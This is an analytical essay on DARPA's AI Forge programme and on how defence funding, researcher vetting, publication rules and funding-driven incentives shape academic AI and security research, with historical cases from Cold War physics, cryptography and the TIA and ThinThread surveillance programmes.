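On 1 June DARPA asked universities what they could offer and gave them three weeks to reply. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) described projects lasting up to a year and costing from $750,000 to "$3M or higher", with several awards a year. DARPA expected to limit key staff to US citizens and permanent residents. It also intended participants to share the intellectual property from the projects, preferably under a liberal open-source licence, and told universities not to reply if they could not accept this.

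DARPA accepted only one response from each university, authorised by its vice president for research or an equivalent official, so individual academics could not reply. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* shows that the research office there collected details of people's expertise and past performance and assembled the university's answer. University managers therefore decided which of their researchers' interests DARPA would hear about. Universities had some say, because DARPA asked them to rank the three subjects by interest. DARPA took the nearly 130 responses it received as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand", though they are clearer evidence that universities want research money.

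Riverside Research, a nonprofit, runs the competition. GovSignals, which runs the programme's online platform, describes the procedure in its guide *About AI Forge*. Riverside sends the solicitation to member universities. Each university may submit one five-page abstract on one challenge, and if it sends several, Riverside counts only the first valid one. A Governing Council chooses which teams will present at a "Pitch Day" and afterwards picks the winners. Riverside then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.

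Under the one-abstract rule, a proposal has to beat its rivals on campus before the council sees it. Suppose one professor wants to help courts test surveillance software and another wants to help drone operators. A university that hopes to win will probably submit the second project because it is closer to DARPA's list, and the council then cannot choose the first.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but not the council's members. Eleven of the sponsors are defence or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and NIST's centre. Whether NSF can protect researchers from the other sponsors' priorities depends on how much power it has on the council.

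For the first round, the council could give each project at most $1.5 million, including overheads, half the $3 million DARPA had mentioned in June. The programme supplies computing power separately. The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their working time on the project, and the results should carry a permissive open-source licence. The work must also qualify as fundamental research, which DARPA ordinarily lets researchers publish.

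GovSignals confirmed that the first round had closed and promised, in *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a schedule for the next round on 23 October. Its programme page listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, published results or winners, so it is too early to say whether the council prefers proposals that serve operators.

### Vetting the researchers

AI Forge also allows only US citizens and permanent residents to lead or co-lead projects. Others can work on projects, but every foreign participant, including permanent residents, needs a written justification, a security form and two identity documents. DARPA must approve these participants before they can join in the pitch phase.

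Broader rules apply to fundamental research paid for by the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. The Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026) tells officials what to check once they have chosen a proposal for a possible award. They look at four aspects of each key researcher's past five years:

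- participation in foreign recruitment programmes that US law calls "malign", such as those that pay scientists to pass on American research without permission
- funding from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or from certain other foreign bodies
- patents from US-funded research that the researcher filed abroad first or did not disclose
- ties to any organisation on 13 government lists, many of which concern Chinese companies and institutions

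The department must refuse to fund a researcher who currently belongs to a malign recruitment programme, and it generally cannot pay for research done with a listed organisation. For less serious ties, officials decide case by case what the researcher must do to reduce the risk. Having co-written a paper with someone at a listed institution is enough to require such measures, but officials are instructed not to reject a proposal for that reason alone.

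The department has struggled to apply its own rules. Sternstein (2026) reported in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that an official watchdog had found two staff members overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. In January 2026 the department announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* that it would develop automated vetting, share information about risks between its branches and carry out more spot checks.

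David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that vets people for US security clearances, told Sternstein that automated tools were very useful for finding patterns in large datasets but human analysts had to judge context and intent. Some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and later dropped nearly all the charges.

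These checks have a legitimate purpose, since some governments try to steal research, but they can also change the research. A professor who hopes for defence money may drop a Chinese co-author years before applying, without any official ever knowing. This could be particularly harmful to work on verification. Researchers who want to develop ways to verify an AI treaty with China would benefit from a partnership like the one American seismologists formed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, but they could not easily fund it with defence money if the Chinese partner were on one of the lists.

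### A year to show results

An AI Forge project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the Governing Council. A short deadline favours work that is already close to succeeding. Research on language shows how much such demands can matter.

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Senior researchers remembered a time when DARPA provided "patient money" without asking for specific results. Teams showed small demonstrations, which colleagues judged by whether any machine had done such a thing before. One interviewee said this changed under Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted teams to run the same measurements every year.

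The interviewees disagreed sharply about whether DARPA's yearly tests were good for research. Some thought the tests had led DARPA to stop funding ideas that did not score well at once, and that neural networks were neglected until 2011 as a result. If they are right, the tests held back the technology behind today's language models. Others thought that using the same tests had helped researchers compare methods, exchange ideas and give up elegant techniques that did not work.

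Memories of events 20 years earlier are weak evidence of cause, and the field had other reasons to start measuring its results. It was growing too large for everyone to know one another, and statistical methods were replacing hand-written rules. A footnote in the paper points to a change in DARPA's priorities as early as the mid-1980s. DARPA probably sped up a shift that would have happened anyway.

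Tests also steer researchers towards whatever the agency measures. DARPA's Explainable AI programme scored explanations by their value to users, so a team that invented a better way to explain a system to judges in court would not have scored any higher for it.

Longer DARPA and IARPA programmes often run in phases, and officials can drop teams between phases because of poor results or new priorities. A team that wants to keep its funding has to watch what the agency wants next. AI Forge eliminates teams before the work begins, first when the council chooses teams for Pitch Day and again when it picks the winners. Losing teams can try again in a later round if their ideas fit that round's challenges.

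But DARPA planned to revise the list of challenges every six months, so officials could rewrite it twice during a single project. A doctoral student who takes five years to finish would see about ten versions. Frequent revision makes sense in a field that moves as fast as AI, but researchers risk spending years on a question that officials may drop.

### The second list

The second-round list has nine challenges instead of 15. It adds a fourth subject, AI assurance, which concerns whether people can justify trusting a system for a particular mission. It also uses a new name for NIST's centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

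One new challenge is controlling AI that does research and runs experiments on its own. In June this was only an example within the challenge on confining agents. Officials also moved the evaluation of AI-produced science from interpretability to assurance.

Some of the challenges that could have helped outsiders are harder to find in the new list. The evaluation of scientific results is still there, and "Maintain Defensible Mission Assurance Over Time" resembles the earlier challenge on predicting performance. "Establish Causal Accountability" may cover the work on slow-building failures, though its title does not indicate whether researchers should work without access to the model's internals. No title mentions the record of a system's parts or common benchmarks. Officials may have merged both into broader challenges, so comparing the titles proves little. It does show that a topic can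 quickly lose its own place on the agenda without any researcher having tried it and failed.

### What officials write when they want research

AI Forge is only one programme, but Widder and colleagues looked for patterns in the language of 7,187 Defense Department solicitations dating from 2007 to 2023. They began with 46,175 solicitations from a US government grants database, kept the 9,292 that came from the department, and discarded files that were not PDFs.

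The researchers used software to search the documents, group successive versions of the same call and sort passages into 40 topics. They then closely read a much smaller number, including three long-running series of calls for basic research and a selection from 101 DARPA documents that mentioned AI. Their conclusions come mostly from this close reading.

The mutual "enlistment" that Widder and colleagues described works partly through language. To improve their chances of a grant, academics learn to describe their research as the solution to a military problem, and officials borrow academic terms. In successive versions of a 2013 call for social science, for instance, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of a then-popular algorithm.

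They also found a recurring argument that they named "one small problem". Officials praise a method, say that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and ask for more research. In a 2021 call, they credited reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, with "dramatic success" at games such as chess, but doubted that it would work on practical problems. Officials thus treat both success and failure as reasons to spend more. DARPA's June list for AI Forge follows the same pattern, describing academic work on the causes of a model's behaviour as promising but adding that national security demands stronger evidence.

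A cancer charity might write in the same way, however, since anyone who pays for research has to explain what is missing. The argument becomes military only when the gap is a military one. Widder and colleagues gave examples of this, including a fellowship whose neuroscience section aimed partly, in 2016, to help soldiers recover from brain injuries with devices that connect the brain to a machine. In later years, the purpose of such devices was to connect soldiers with AI systems.

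Their evidence shows that officials changed what they asked for, but not how much researchers changed their work. They described their readings as "indicative" and did not compare the documents with calls from civilian agencies. Officials may also exaggerate the military value of research to satisfy their superiors, just as academics exaggerate it to win grants. The team behind ROME, which used DARPA money to study how language models recall facts, seems to have been drawn very little into military work.

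Gururaja and Widder each worked on both the study of solicitations and the interviews with language researchers, so the two papers are not independent evidence that military funding shapes AI research. Gururaja also disclosed that military funding partly supported his work.

### What it costs to change a scientist's mind

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, found that it takes a substantial amount of money to move a scientist even to a slightly different topic. The study used data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which sometimes invites applications on chosen topics.

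An early draft put figures on this. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes its summary, according to which moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. If *b* is the scientist's usual yearly funding, then

4*b* − *b* = $1,000,000

so *b* is about $333,000, and the scientist would need about $1.33 million a year to make the move.

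At that price, the maximum award of $1.5 million in AI Forge's first round would move one scientist by slightly more than one standard deviation for a year. If two professors shared it equally, each would get $750,000, well short of the amount needed to move either of them that far, and they would also have to pay students, other staff and overheads from it. The cost figures are only a rough guide because they come from medicine, where changing topic may require a new laboratory, while a computer scientist may need only new data and time to read. The published summary also omits these figures.

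Whether the topic suits the scientist matters more than the money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were much more likely to apply when a funding call closely matched their past research. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

A security agency seems to change a field mainly by choosing which existing researchers get money to do more. It might fund three more students for a cryptographer who already works on encrypted search, but none for a colleague who studies anonymous messaging. Ten years later, the field would have many more experts on encrypted search, even though no one had to change their mind. Students have less past work to abandon, so they may be much cheaper to influence than professors. Officials seem to understand this, since the fellowship that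 Widder and colleagues criticised for its military neuroscience is also meant to train students "for the defense workforce".

Myers found that the topics funders chose attracted more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering research. This helps an agency that has chosen its question well, but productive scientists working on a bad question will not help the public much.

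### Did military money redirect physics?

The strongest historical evidence of military influence on research comes from American physics after the Second World War. The military supplied 96% of the money for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser, 2020).

In a 1987 article, Forman argued that military funding had changed what physicists did and what they valued. He thought they had turned towards the techniques and devices that national security required, while mistakenly believing that they were using the armed forces' money to pursue their own curiosity.

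Another historian, Daniel Kevles, gave a more favourable account a few years later in *Cold war and hot physics*. He agreed that defence-related agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, and that physics became part of a national-security research network. But he stressed that physics flourished and became more diverse. The money supported high-energy particle physics, which studies the smallest constituents of matter, as well as electronics with direct military uses. Scientists also gained influence, and from 1951 they had a committee with access to the White House, though they used it partly to speed up the missile programme.

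The two historians could agree on nearly all these facts, but they differ over what would have happened without military money. To show that the military diverted physics, Forman needs some idea of what physicists would have studied with other funding, and no similar country or civilian agency provides a clean comparison. *Physics between War and Peace* points out that the war changed every part of American science funding, including the civilian NSF.

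Kevles's evidence counts against the simplest version of Forman's thesis, in which the military crowded out everything it could not use, but it does not rule out a large change of emphasis. A whole field can grow while the parts its patron prefers grow fastest. Seismology grew this way under VELA, which helped the study of plate tectonics as well as the detection of nuclear tests.

Computer scientists today have a wider choice of funders than physicists had in 1954. The Defense Department supplies less than half of the federal money for university research in their field, and companies and philanthropies also pay for work on AI. But reliance on the department varies widely between universities. Widder and colleagues reported that Carnegie Mellon University, one of the leading centres for AI research, gets 42% of all its research funding from the department. A professor there who refuses defence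 money gives up far more funding than one at a university that receives little of it.

### Would anyone else pay?

DARPA defends AI Forge mainly by arguing that companies underfund research on problems specific to national security because it has no immediate commercial payoff. The programme's announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), adds that universities lack the computing power to study the largest models, while companies have little time for slow, mission-driven work. The programme would give academics access to both the models and the computers.

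Some people who worry about the dangers of AI circulated the programme manager's letter, *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, on the forum LessWrong. They called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research, which tries to make AI do what people intend, into government and military use. Widder and colleagues would presumably call that enlistment. But if armed forces are going to use AI anyway, it is better that they can understand and stop it.

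The argument for agency funding is most convincing for problems that few companies have. Hardly any business needs an AI agent that can work across several classification levels without leaking information between them. The argument is weaker for interpretability in general, which companies and charities already fund.

The companies at the workshop also stood to benefit from the research. They helped choose the problems, and they will be able to use the results under open-source licences without having paid for the work. DARPA tells them that joining will improve their national-security credentials and let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI. Their agreement that a problem needs public money is therefore not strong evidence that they would never have paid to solve it.

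Underfunding is a better argument for public money than for letting a security agency choose the research questions. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, wanted the White House science office and NSF to make AI assurance and security a priority, with DARPA and other agencies contributing expertise. Under that plan, the government would still fund research that companies neglect, but civilian officials would have more say over its purpose.

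Tools for outside control need such support even more than tools for operators do. A company gains little from helping a court examine its government customers, and an agency has little reason to list the court's needs among its research priorities. NSF, the obvious alternative, has fallen behind on its grants. Some researchers who want to build tools for courts may have to present them as tools for operators or not build them.

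## Who decides what may be published

An agency that pays for research may also control who sees the results. In the United States, this depends largely on whether officials count the work as fundamental research, which they usually decide before the work begins and its results are known. Researchers can ordinarily publish fundamental research without permission, but they may need written permission to publish other work, even when nothing in it is secret.

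### The cryptographers' quarrel with the NSA

Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious research on codes, and the NSA had little reason to worry about what professors published. That changed when academics began to design strong ciphers that anyone could use. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was sponsoring a conference, that papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. He wrote as a private citizen, but researchers still had to take the threat of prosecution seriously.

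The following year George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device and instead received a secrecy order forbidding him to tell people about it. US law allows such orders when disclosure might harm national security, no matter who funded the work. The government lifted the order within months, after the university protested and the case became public.

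The dispute reached research funding in 1980, when the NSA offered to pay for part of a grant proposal that Leonard Adleman, one of the three inventors of RSA, had submitted to NSF. Adleman had chosen a civilian funder and did not want an intelligence agency to gain a say over his results.

A study group of academics and officials then recommended a voluntary scheme. Authors could send their papers to the NSA before publication and refuse any changes it requested. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The scheme left the decision with authors, which was much better for researchers than a secrecy order. But authors could not easily weigh a request whose reasons were secret, and some would have found it hard to refuse the NSA.

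### What Directive 189 promised

The Reagan administration was worried about much more than cryptography. In December 1982 the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* ordered a review to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Such a policy would have let officials restrict research that did not qualify as classified.

Nearly three years later, the administration adopted almost the opposite policy in its *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive drew on a National Academy of Sciences study chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel had found that a lot of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication were only a minor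 source.

Directive 189 covers fundamental research that the government pays for at colleges, universities and laboratories. It works as follows:

1. Before making an award, the agency decides whether the research needs to be classified, meaning officially secret.
2. If so, the agency controls the results through its standard procedures for secret information.
3. If not, the agency may not restrict how researchers do the work or report it, except where a statute allows.
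4. The agency reviews its awards periodically and can still classify the work later.

The directive made research harder to restrict by requiring officials to classify it. Classified research needs cleared staff and secure premises, and a university may well refuse to do it. An official who wants to avoid a little embarrassment is unlikely to go to that much trouble, whereas asking for an unclassified paper to be held back would take little effort.

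But the directive left officials some discretion. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". This definition is harder to apply to a new kind of work, such as testing an intelligence agency's AI, than to an established field such as astronomy, because nobody can point to what researchers ordinarily do. The directive also makes a wide exception for statutes. The secrecy order against Davida rested on a statute, so Directive 189 would not have protected him.

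Scientists mostly welcomed the policy. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an article in *Physics Today* that November, called it a milestone in a debate that had begun in 1976, but added that the policy would have to be judged by how it worked in practice. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, was more suspicious. It argued that a careful reading of the directive, and of the memorandum sent with it to Cabinet officers, revealed a loophole.

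The Pentagon has reminded its staff of the policy several times, which suggests that some were not following it. According to *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a 2008 memorandum responded to complaints that restrictions on unclassified research had grown after the attacks of September 2001. Two years later Ashton Carter, then the under secretary responsible for buying weapons and technology, issued a nearly identical memorandum, and FAS could not see what had prompted it. The department published further guidance in August 2025.

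### A project that can publish

Suppose a university team applies to DARPA for funding to measure how often surveillance software flags innocent people. The team plans to use public video and software that anyone can download.

The team has to say in its proposal whether it thinks the research is fundamental, and why. Under DARPA's general terms, last updated in July 2025, the agency "does not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for fundamental research. But the terms give the government "sole discretion" to decide whether the work is fundamental and whether to pay for it through a grant, a cooperative agreement or a contract.

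This team has a strong case that its work is fundamental research. According to COGR, an association that advises research universities on federal rules, the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance is that officials should presume basic research is fundamental, and applied research too if it takes place on a university campus. They should also avoid reviewing papers before publication unless a statute or regulation requires it. If DARPA agrees that the work is fundamental, the team can freely publish an error rate even if it is embarrassing.

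If DARPA likes a proposal but disagrees that the research is fundamental, it can work with the team to change the plan until the research qualifies. Otherwise the team has to accept restrictions on publishing to get the award. Either choice may affect what the public learns. To keep the right to publish, the team might drop the experiment that worried officials.

DARPA's terms let a university challenge a refusal based on a researcher's foreign ties, and a higher Pentagon office then mediates. The government has discretion over the decision about fundamental research.

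### A project that needs permission

Now suppose the agency offers the team footage from its own cameras and the software its analysts use. A court or legislative committee would learn much more from this test, because it concerns a system the government runs. However, the agency marks the footage and software as controlled unclassified information (CUI) and pays for the work by contract.

Officials restrict who may handle or release controlled unclassified information (CUI). It closely resembles the "sensitive, but unclassified" category that the White House was considering in 1982. The Pentagon's contract rules use a related term, *covered defense information*. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* gives the definition that contracting officers have used since February 2026. The definition includes controlled information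 that the department marks and gives to a contractor, and controlled information that the contractor develops while doing the work.

The team's results could therefore become covered defense information. The definition includes technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to controls on its release. Technical information includes data sets, reports, analyses and source code, which make up most of what a computer scientist produces. The definition excludes information that is already lawfully public.

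The Pentagon's standard clause on publication is DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), also known by its number, 252.204-7000. (DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the government's general rules on contracts.) It forbids the contractor to release "any unclassified information, regardless of medium" about any part of the contract, or about any programme related to it. There are three ways out:

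- The contracting officer, who manages the contract for the government, approves the release in writing.
- The information was already public.
- The contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research and involves no covered defense information.

The team cannot use the third exception because its project involves the agency's marked footage, and even one data set of such footage rules the exception out. So the team has to request a prepublication review from the contracting officer at least ten business days before it wants to release anything. The request must state exactly what the team would release, in what form and why.

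The DFARS clause sets a deadline for the team but not for the officer. It does not list acceptable reasons for refusing or require the officer to give one. If the officer never answers, a team trying to meet a conference deadline is in the same position as if the officer had refused.

The university team may also be working as a subcontractor to a company. The company has to put a similar restriction in the subcontract, and the team sends its request to publish through the company. If the company also sells the surveillance software, it will see the criticism before the government does and may have its own reasons to delay the paper.

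Officials can sometimes split a project so that part of it can be published. DARPA accepts that a subcontractor's work may be fundamental research even if the main contractor's is not, and vice versa. COGR reported that the 2025 guidance also advises officials against restricting the fundamental parts of a shared award. For example, a professor could test public software and publish the results, while a company tests the agency's version under restrictions. The public would then learn only about software the agency does not use.

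AI Forge is limited to fundamental research, which protects universities' right to publish. But the limit will probably make it hard for them to study agencies' real systems if details of those systems are controlled unclassified information (CUI).

University associations have objected to the disclosure clause for years. The Department of Defense (2013) amended it to address fundamental research. AAU, which represents 69 research universities, says that it and COGR later told the department the language could still impose unnecessary and harmful restrictions on such research. Part of the problem may be that contractors must wait for an official's written determination before disclosing their work, whereas Directive 189 makes openness the default unless an official acts.

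### Changes under way in 2026

The rules on contracts are changing as part of a wider effort by the Trump administration to shorten them. The Department of War's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations* lists dozens of rewritten parts, including a February 2026 version of the part governing use of the disclosure clause. The law firm Miles & Stockbridge judged the changes to the cybersecurity rules mostly structural in *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. The new text is officially temporary, and the firm expected the department to take a few years to make it permanent. Meanwhile, contracts may contain a mixture of old and new clauses.

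Anyone who holds controlled unclassified information (CUI) under a defence contract must also protect the computers that store it, which is a burden for a university laboratory used to sharing files. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026) suspended the next stage, due in November, of its scheme for certifying contractors' cybersecurity. Officials can still ask contractors to assess themselves, and the basic safeguards remain compulsory. The suspension may save some laboratories money, but it does not give them more freedom to publish.

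Civilian agencies may soon use similar rules on controlled unclassified information (CUI). In June 2026 the council responsible for federal contract rules proposed a government-wide version. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, welcomed that the proposal appears to exclude fundamental research in every field. An earlier draft could have been read as excluding only research in science, technology and engineering. The broader exclusion matters for research on how courts and legislatures might oversee AI, because much of it is law or social science.

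EDUCAUSE also wanted the council to make clearer that contractors need not work out whether unmarked information is CUI. It pointed out that officials have made mistakes identifying and marking such information. Without that clarification, a nervous university might hold back a paper that no official had asked it to withhold. The council had not issued the final rule when EDUCAUSE wrote.

In May 2026, the White House budget office published a separate proposal that would change the terms of grants and cooperative agreements across the government. *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (Smith, Hudson and Asbury, 2026) sets out the Association of American Universities' objections to the proposal, including its new restrictions on communicating scientific findings, its limits on paying for publication, and the vague grounds on which officials could suddenly end a grant.

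If officials can end grants at will, they could affect publication without ever reviewing a paper. A team in the second year of a four-year project may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses its funder. Smith and colleagues also complained that the proposal would increase political influence over which projects receive funding. The budget office says its changes are about accountability for public money, which AAU agrees is a proper aim.

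Congress has blocked the proposal, but AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) warns that the block expires on 11 December. The White House therefore has to wait until mid-December to finish the rule, as Knott (2026) reported in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*. DARPA uses cooperative agreements more than grants, and the proposal covers both, so the outcome matters to researchers who thought they had avoided the restrictions in contracts.

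### The withdrawn talk on Tor

A researcher's own employer can also stop a publication. In July 2014 the organisers of Black Hat, a computer-security conference, cancelled a talk about identifying people who use Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. The research came from the Software Engineering Institute, which Carnegie Mellon University runs and the Defense Department funds. The organisers said lawyers for the university and the institute had told them that neither institution had approved the material for public release.

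The explanation did not mention any order from the Pentagon, so the cancellation does not prove censorship by the funder. The university might have worried about legal trouble or harm to Tor's users. But an institute that depends on defence contracts has reason to be careful even without orders, and outsiders cannot tell which concern led to the cancellation.

Publication can also help the state against citizens. In this case, a detailed public account of the weakness could have helped governments watch the dissidents and journalists who use Tor to avoid surveillance. But Tor's developers needed to know about the weakness to fix it. Telling them privately and publishing after a repair would have served users better than publishing immediately or staying silent indefinitely.

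### The case for holding results back

Security agencies have legitimate reasons to restrict the publication of some research. A report that lists the lighting and camera angles at which surveillance software fails is useful to a court, but also to a smuggler. Footage from real cameras shows people who have not agreed to appear in a data set. Someone who plants trojans in AI models can use a paper on detecting them to design one that the detector will miss.

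Foreign governments also try to acquire American research before it is published. In explaining the directive in 1985, the White House described university research as a small but significant target of Soviet-bloc intelligence and warned that the problem might grow. According to COGR, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center named AI among the fields most vulnerable to foreign exploitation in August 2025 and advised universities to limit how much unpublished work they share.

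A House of Representatives committee counted about 1,400 publications between June 2023 and June 2025 that had Pentagon funding and acknowledged collaboration with Chinese organisations. More than 700 of them involved bodies connected with China's defence research and industry. COGR noted that people had questioned the accuracy of the underlying data.

Even if the numbers are right, they do little to support prepublication review. Anyone in China could read these papers, whether or not a Chinese scientist had helped write them. The committee's stronger worry is what collaborators learn from working together, such as which experiments failed and how to make the equipment work. Vetting researchers deals with that problem more directly than delaying their papers does.

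A better argument for review is that it may persuade an agency to let outsiders test its software. Few officials would hand over operational software to a professor who was free to publish anything about it, but they might agree if they could remove details such as a camera's location or a suspect's face before publication. A restricted study is better than none, provided that the review is confined to such details.

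The disclosure clause contains no such limit, so an officer can refuse to release an error rate as easily as a camera's location. A narrower clause could list the kinds of detail the agency may remove, give the officer a deadline, and leave the team's conclusions alone. This would protect most of the information the agency has good reason to keep secret, though in a few cases an adversary would want to know the conclusion itself, such as "the software never recognises people in hats".

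### How missing papers change the evidence

Publication decisions matter most when people rely on many studies together. Suppose an agency pays for 50 studies of its surveillance software. In 40, the software flags 4% of innocent people. In the other ten, which use more difficult footage, it flags 14%. If each study counts equally, the average is 6%.

The agency now withholds some of the ten unwelcome studies:

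| Studies withheld | Share of all studies | Average in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 4.0% |

The agency withholds a fifth of the studies, which reduces the apparent error rate by a third even though no researcher has falsified anything and every published paper is accurate. If the software scanned 100,000 innocent people, a legislature would expect it to flag 4,000 of them, but it would actually flag 6,000.

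The size of the shift depends on how many studies are missing and how different they are. If *w* is the share withheld, *m* is the true average and *u* is the average in the withheld studies, the published average is too low by

*w*(*u* − *m*) / (1 − *w*)

With ten studies missing, this is 0.2 × (14 − 6) / 0.8, or 2 percentage points. If the agency went on withholding the same share, paying for more studies would leave the published average at 4%, and people would trust it more because it rested on more papers.

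Outsiders could not tell from the published papers alone whether an agency had withheld others. An agency that paid for 40 studies and published them all would leave the same public record as one that paid for 50 and withheld ten. Statisticians can sometimes spot gaps in published results, but they have to assume what the full pattern should look like.

The same distortion can occur even if every official follows the rules honestly and nobody tries to hide bad news. Suppose the 40 studies used public footage and counted as fundamental research, while the ten used the agency's own footage and fell under the disclosure clause. Officials might withhold all ten because they contained CUI. If the agency's cameras produce worse pictures than the public footage, the published record would again be too favourable.

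It is hard to know how often security agencies withhold results. Surveys in public health have found researchers who said that government funders pressed them to delay, alter or abandon unwelcome findings. Health departments do not have the same reasons for secrecy or the same contract clauses, so those surveys are weak evidence of how common the problem is in defence research. Security agencies have also published unfavourable results, as IARPA did with TrojAI's failures.

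A public register of funded projects would make missing results easier to notice. If it listed all 50 studies when they began, along with what each set out to measure, anyone could see that ten were never published. That would not prove suppression, since teams also run out of money, make mistakes or fail to interest a journal. But a legislature would know which ten to ask about, and could estimate how much the missing results might raise the average error rate. If the rate in those ten could have been as high as 20%, the average across all 50 could be as high as 7.2%.

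The register would have to record the research question as well as the award. Readers could not tell which result was missing if it showed only that a university received $1 million for "computer vision". In its response to the 2026 proposal on grants, FAS recommended that the government require grantees to report their results, including null or negative ones, and let applicants share their proposals publicly. These two measures would supply much of what the register needs for grants. Contracts would need a similar rule, and an agency would still have to agree to publish at least the research question for projects that use its own data.

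## Whether the state adopts the limits it has paid for

Agencies rarely explain in public why they adopt a privacy tool they have paid for or leave it unused. The best-documented cases are those that led to a scandal, an official inquiry or a lawsuit, so agencies may have adopted some limits that no one has written about.

### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 DARPA began Total Information Awareness (TIA), a programme to prevent terrorist attacks by searching government databases and Americans' personal records for signs of a plot. The National Academies' *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) lists privacy protection among the technologies TIA was developing, alongside data searching, translation and pattern recognition. One planned tool, the "privacy appliance", would have stood between analysts and a database, hidden people's names until an analyst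 had authority to see them, and recorded every search.

TIA soon met a public outcry, partly because its head, John Poindexter, had been central to the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s. He resigned in August 2003, and Congress withdrew the programme's funding later that year. However, the law still allowed funding for some counter-terrorism tools, which it described only in a classified annex, provided that agencies used them for operations abroad or foreign intelligence.

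*TIA Lives On* (National Journal, 2006), by Shane Harris, is the most detailed account of what happened next. Harris used documents and anonymous intelligence sources to trace two of TIA's most important parts to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters.

| Project under TIA | Purpose | Name at ARDA | What Harris learned about its funding |
|---|---|---|---|
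| Information Awareness Prototype System | Connecting TIA's search and analysis tools | Basketball | $19 million contract from 2002; still funded in September 2004 |
| Genoa II | Helping analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks | Topsail | $3.7 million contract in October 2005; officials were cancelling it by early 2006 |

Officials described Basketball in exactly the words they had used for the TIA prototype, so anyone who compared the documents could see the link despite the new names. One contractor's employee reminded colleagues that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion".

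Harris was less certain about the privacy research. He wrote that the prototype's privacy protections "may have been discontinued or scaled back" after the move. His evidence shows that the search tools outlived the public programme, but not that anyone decided to remove the protections. He also found no proof that the NSA used TIA's tools in its surveillance of Americans' calls and emails, and a former deputy of Poindexter's denied that it had done so as part of his research.

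Even the senators who had helped to close TIA struggled to find out what had happened to it. At a hearing in February 2006, Ron Wyden asked whether several of Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, offered to answer in a closed session.

Congress had closed the programme that the public could see, but agencies still wanted better ways to search data. ARDA already had a similar $64 million research programme that employed some of the same researchers, according to an Associated Press story quoted in unassimilatible's *Total Information Awareness, Disguised And Alive*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Congress could instead have let the work continue on condition that every version included the privacy tools. TIA's critics had good reasons to reject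 that bargain, since the tools were unproven and might have made mass searches of personal records easier to accept. But closing the programme left nobody outside the agencies able to insist on the protections.

### ThinThread and Trailblazer

In the late 1990s a small NSA team that included the mathematician William Binney built ThinThread, a system for sorting through phone calls and emails. Siobhan Gorman reported in the *Baltimore Sun* in 2006 that ThinThread encrypted information identifying Americans. Analysts could look for suspicious patterns without knowing whose data they were seeing, and could decrypt an identity only when they had evidence of a threat. The system also automatically recorded what analysts did.

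The NSA instead chose Trailblazer, a much larger programme that relied on contractors and commercial technology and had no such protections. According to Gorman's sources, after the attacks of September 2001 the agency did use ThinThread's method of linking phone records, but left out the encryption and the monitoring of analysts.

Hayden, then the NSA's director, later said that ThinThread could not handle the volume of modern communications. Before the 2001 attacks, NSA lawyers had also doubted that the agency could lawfully collect Americans' data, even if it encrypted the data at once. After the attacks, President Bush authorised surveillance without warrants, so the agency believed it no longer needed encryption to justify collecting the data. If this account is right, the encryption never gave the NSA a legal advantage.

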